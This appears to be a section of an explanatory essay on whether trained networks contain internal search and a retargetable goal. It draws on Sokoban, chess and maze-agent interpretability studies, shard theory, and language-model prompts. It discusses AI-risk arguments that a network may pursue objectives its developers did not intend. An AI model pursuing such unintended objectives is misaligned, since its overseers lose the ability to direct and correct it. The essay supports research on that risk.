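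The evidence from trained networks is mixed on this point. The Sokoban network's extension kernels encode how boxes move, which would be useful for many goals that involve moving boxes, but its rules for avoiding unsolvable positions would not transfer as widely. Leela's learned caution is even more closely tied to winning. In a cooperative help-mate, a habit of protecting one's own king could rule out the solution. These examples favour Shah's expectation, though both networks were trained on a single goal, so nothing in their training rewarded keeping heuristics general.

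### How much of the required structure has been found

No network studied so far has everything that Wentworth's proposal needs. The maze-solving mouse can be given a new destination, but it has no known search process. The Sokoban network does a modest search, but nobody has shown that it can be given a new objective. In the couplet experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a sensible line around an injected word, but the injection changed the line's last word, not the model's objective.

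*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tested the proposal directly on a small agent in a simple open-ended environment. Linear probes trained to find information about the agent's goals did no better on its activations than on its raw observations. The researcher therefore found no sign that the agent represented a goal internally, and could not control the agent by editing one.

Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on other objectives, then transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of a copy's 5 million parameters into the original. The original agent then performed as well on the new objective as the fine-tuned copy, so changing at most 1% of its weights was enough to change its objective.

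Those weights are still not a goal slot in Wentworth's sense, because the researcher had to train a copy on the new goal to learn what to transplant. Retargeting is meant to avoid that training. *Searching for Goals*, another write-up of the same project, concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes for particular goals but no retargetable long-term reasoning. The work is preliminary and covers one small agent that may not have needed to plan. A failed linear probe also cannot rule out a goal encoded in some other form.

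### Several goals, or many heuristics

Wentworth's proposal also assumes that the network has one search with one goal to replace. Alex Turner, who worked on the maze-solving mouse, favours shard theory, which holds that different situations activate different goals. Turner's team first described the mouse as having a cheese goal and a corner goal, but later decided that this was too simple, because in some mazes the mouse settles well short of the corner.

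One way to make the contrast precise is to suppose that a unified maximizer chooses the action *a* that makes

*U*(outcome of *a*)

as large as possible, where *U* assigns a value to every outcome. On Turner's picture, the network would instead choose the action with the largest total

Σ*ₖ* *wₖ*(*s*) · *pₖ*(*a*)

where *pₖ*(*a*) is how strongly goal *k* favours the action, and *wₖ*(*s*) is how strongly the present situation *s* activates that goal. Two situations that offer the same outcomes can then lead to different choices. The mouse may be an example, because it seems to prefer cheese that looks close in the picture even when the walk is equally long.

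However, behaviour alone cannot show which of these formulas is right. A maximizer that valued cheese more when it was near the corner would act much as the mouse does. The steering experiments give Turner's account more support, because researchers weakened the pull of the cheese and strengthened the pull of the corner with separate changes. If advanced systems work this way, retargeting them would mean finding and adjusting many influences, and missing one could leave an unwanted goal in place.

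Others see trained networks as large collections of heuristics. The reader who debated Jenner took roughly this view of Leela, and Shah expects search to play a minor role, which is consistent with it. The view fits much of what researchers have found in Leela, such as its learned caution and its separate attention heads for different kinds of tactics.

A collection of simple rules can carry out a search. Each extension kernel in the Sokoban network is a simple rule that makes no reference to a finished solution. The network plans by repeatedly applying these rules to representations of future moves until routes connect or fail. So finding heuristics inside a network doesn't rule out search. Researchers also need to know what the heuristics operate on and how they combine.

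### From an optimized network to an optimizing one

Some writers on AI risk argue that because training optimizes a network, a capable network will itself be an optimizer with its own goal. This conclusion holds only if the network learns to plan, its plans serve an objective that stays fairly stable across situations, and the planning still works outside the training task. It is alarming only if the objective also differs from what people intended.

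The studies support the step about planning far better than the other steps. The Sokoban network is a clear counterexample to the claim that trained networks only react to their inputs and never plan internally. But the studies do not show that training generally produces a unified maximizer. They are also weak evidence of how often other networks learn to plan. Researchers chose chess and Sokoban because looking ahead is so useful there, and the DRC's design suits planning on a grid.

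Even a network that searches might lack a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have one, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. The mouse suggests that it might not be necessary, since the mouse heads competently for the wrong place but is not known to search. A network that does not meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer can therefore still pursue something its developers did not intend.

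### Is a prompt a goal slot?

A sceptic might reply that narrow games and small networks provide little evidence about current language-model agents. The chess, Sokoban and maze networks each learned a single task, whereas a user can give a language-model agent a new goal in a prompt. If the user replaces "book me a flight" with "find the bug in this program", the goal changes but the weights stay the same.

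This makes the agent retargetable by the standard of the warehouse cart, and its range of goals is far wider than in any of the games. Wentworth makes a similar argument about people. He lists tasks that one colleague had to handle over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas, and infers that humans have a general ability to plan for whatever goal they receive.

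But an agent's response to a prompt shows only that its behaviour can be retargeted. The model might have learned a different set of responses for each kind of request, as the toy agent had reflexes for particular goals. It might also do most of its searching in the text it writes, in which case no single forward pass would have to contain a search with a goal slot.

A prompt also doesn't set the goal directly. The model has to interpret the request, and it can refuse. If a user asks for a computer virus and the model declines, it is acting on something other than the goal in the prompt. Shah raised the same problem with Wentworth's proposal, pointing out that a person or system that keeps taking on new tasks must have a part that chooses them. Wentworth answered that he would retarget the "outermost call", the search that sets the goals for all the others. A prompt can change only the goals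 below that level, and the weights determine how the model responds to it.

The prompt is therefore a goal slot for tasks, but it doesn't set whatever leads the model to accept or refuse them. To test whether the model also has an internal goal slot, researchers could let it read one task, replace its internal representation of that task with the representation of another, and check whether it then plans competently for the new one. The experiments that changed a rhyme or a decision to call a tool are small steps in this direction. Looking for an outermost goal would be harder, because researchers would need situations in which the assigned task conflicts with what training rewarded, and a change inside the model that shifts its choice in the same way across many tasks.
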